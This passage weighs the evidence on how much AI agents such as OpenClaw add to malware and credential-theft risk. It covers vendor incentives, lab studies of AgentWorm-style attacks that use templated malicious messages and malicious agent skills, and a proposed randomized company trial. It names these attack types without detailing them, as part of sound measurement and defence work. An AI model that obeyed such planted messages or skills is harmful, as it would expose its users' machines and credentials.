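There are few confirmed victims. The clearest cases involving agents are one Mac that Field Effect investigated and one stolen OpenClaw folder that Hudson Rock reported. The larger counts are of installs, packages and stolen files, which can't be converted into a number of people. The true number of victims is certainly higher than the confirmed number, because many never find out and companies have little reason to publicize an infection.

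The number of agents in use is just as uncertain. OpenClaw has more than 300,000 stars on GitHub but only about 40,000 active instances in its telemetry, since people often star a project to bookmark it without installing it. Bloom's study covered millions of agents of all kinds, with an average of three on each machine. Estimates of the risk per agent could differ by a factor of 100 depending on which of these figures is used.

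Most of the counts come from companies with products to sell, which gives them a reason to describe attacks as new. Trend Micro, CrowdStrike and Fogel's employer all end their analyses by promoting their own products. Vendors are therefore more credible when they play down an attack's novelty, as Trend Micro does when it calls AMOS old malware. The companies are also not always independent of one another. Unit 42 relies partly on Koi's count of malicious skills, and Unit 42's parent company now lists Koi's agent-security product among its own.

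Academic researchers have less commercial reason to exaggerate the risk, although they also benefit from striking results. The 2026 university studies of AgentWorm and similar attacks show what can work in a laboratory but do not measure how often such attacks happen. Zhang and colleagues add that they used fixed templates for their malicious messages and did not test which parts of the wording mattered, so even the laboratory rates could change with different wording.

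Government sources have been more useful for advice than for measurement. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore called the keyv worm an npm supply chain attack in the title of its 2026 notice, and that description fits the sceptics' view. David C holds a senior technical post at the UK agency, but the signed article is an argument about how models work and contains no incident figures.

The comparison group is the hardest part to replace. In an invented example, 10,000 machines with agents have 30 infections in a year, 25 of them through the agent, while 10,000 similar machines without agents have 20. Agents have added only 10 infections, because many of the 25 victims would have picked up malware some other way. Agents could even reduce infections if they refused installers that their users would have run.

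A large company could measure how much agents add to security risk by giving them to a random half of its teams for several months, then counting packages installed, malware blocked and credentials stolen in both halves. Comparing people who already use agents with people who don't would mislead, because heavy users are often developers, who install more software and hold more valuable credentials. Infections are rare, so the first two counts would probably produce a result long before the third.
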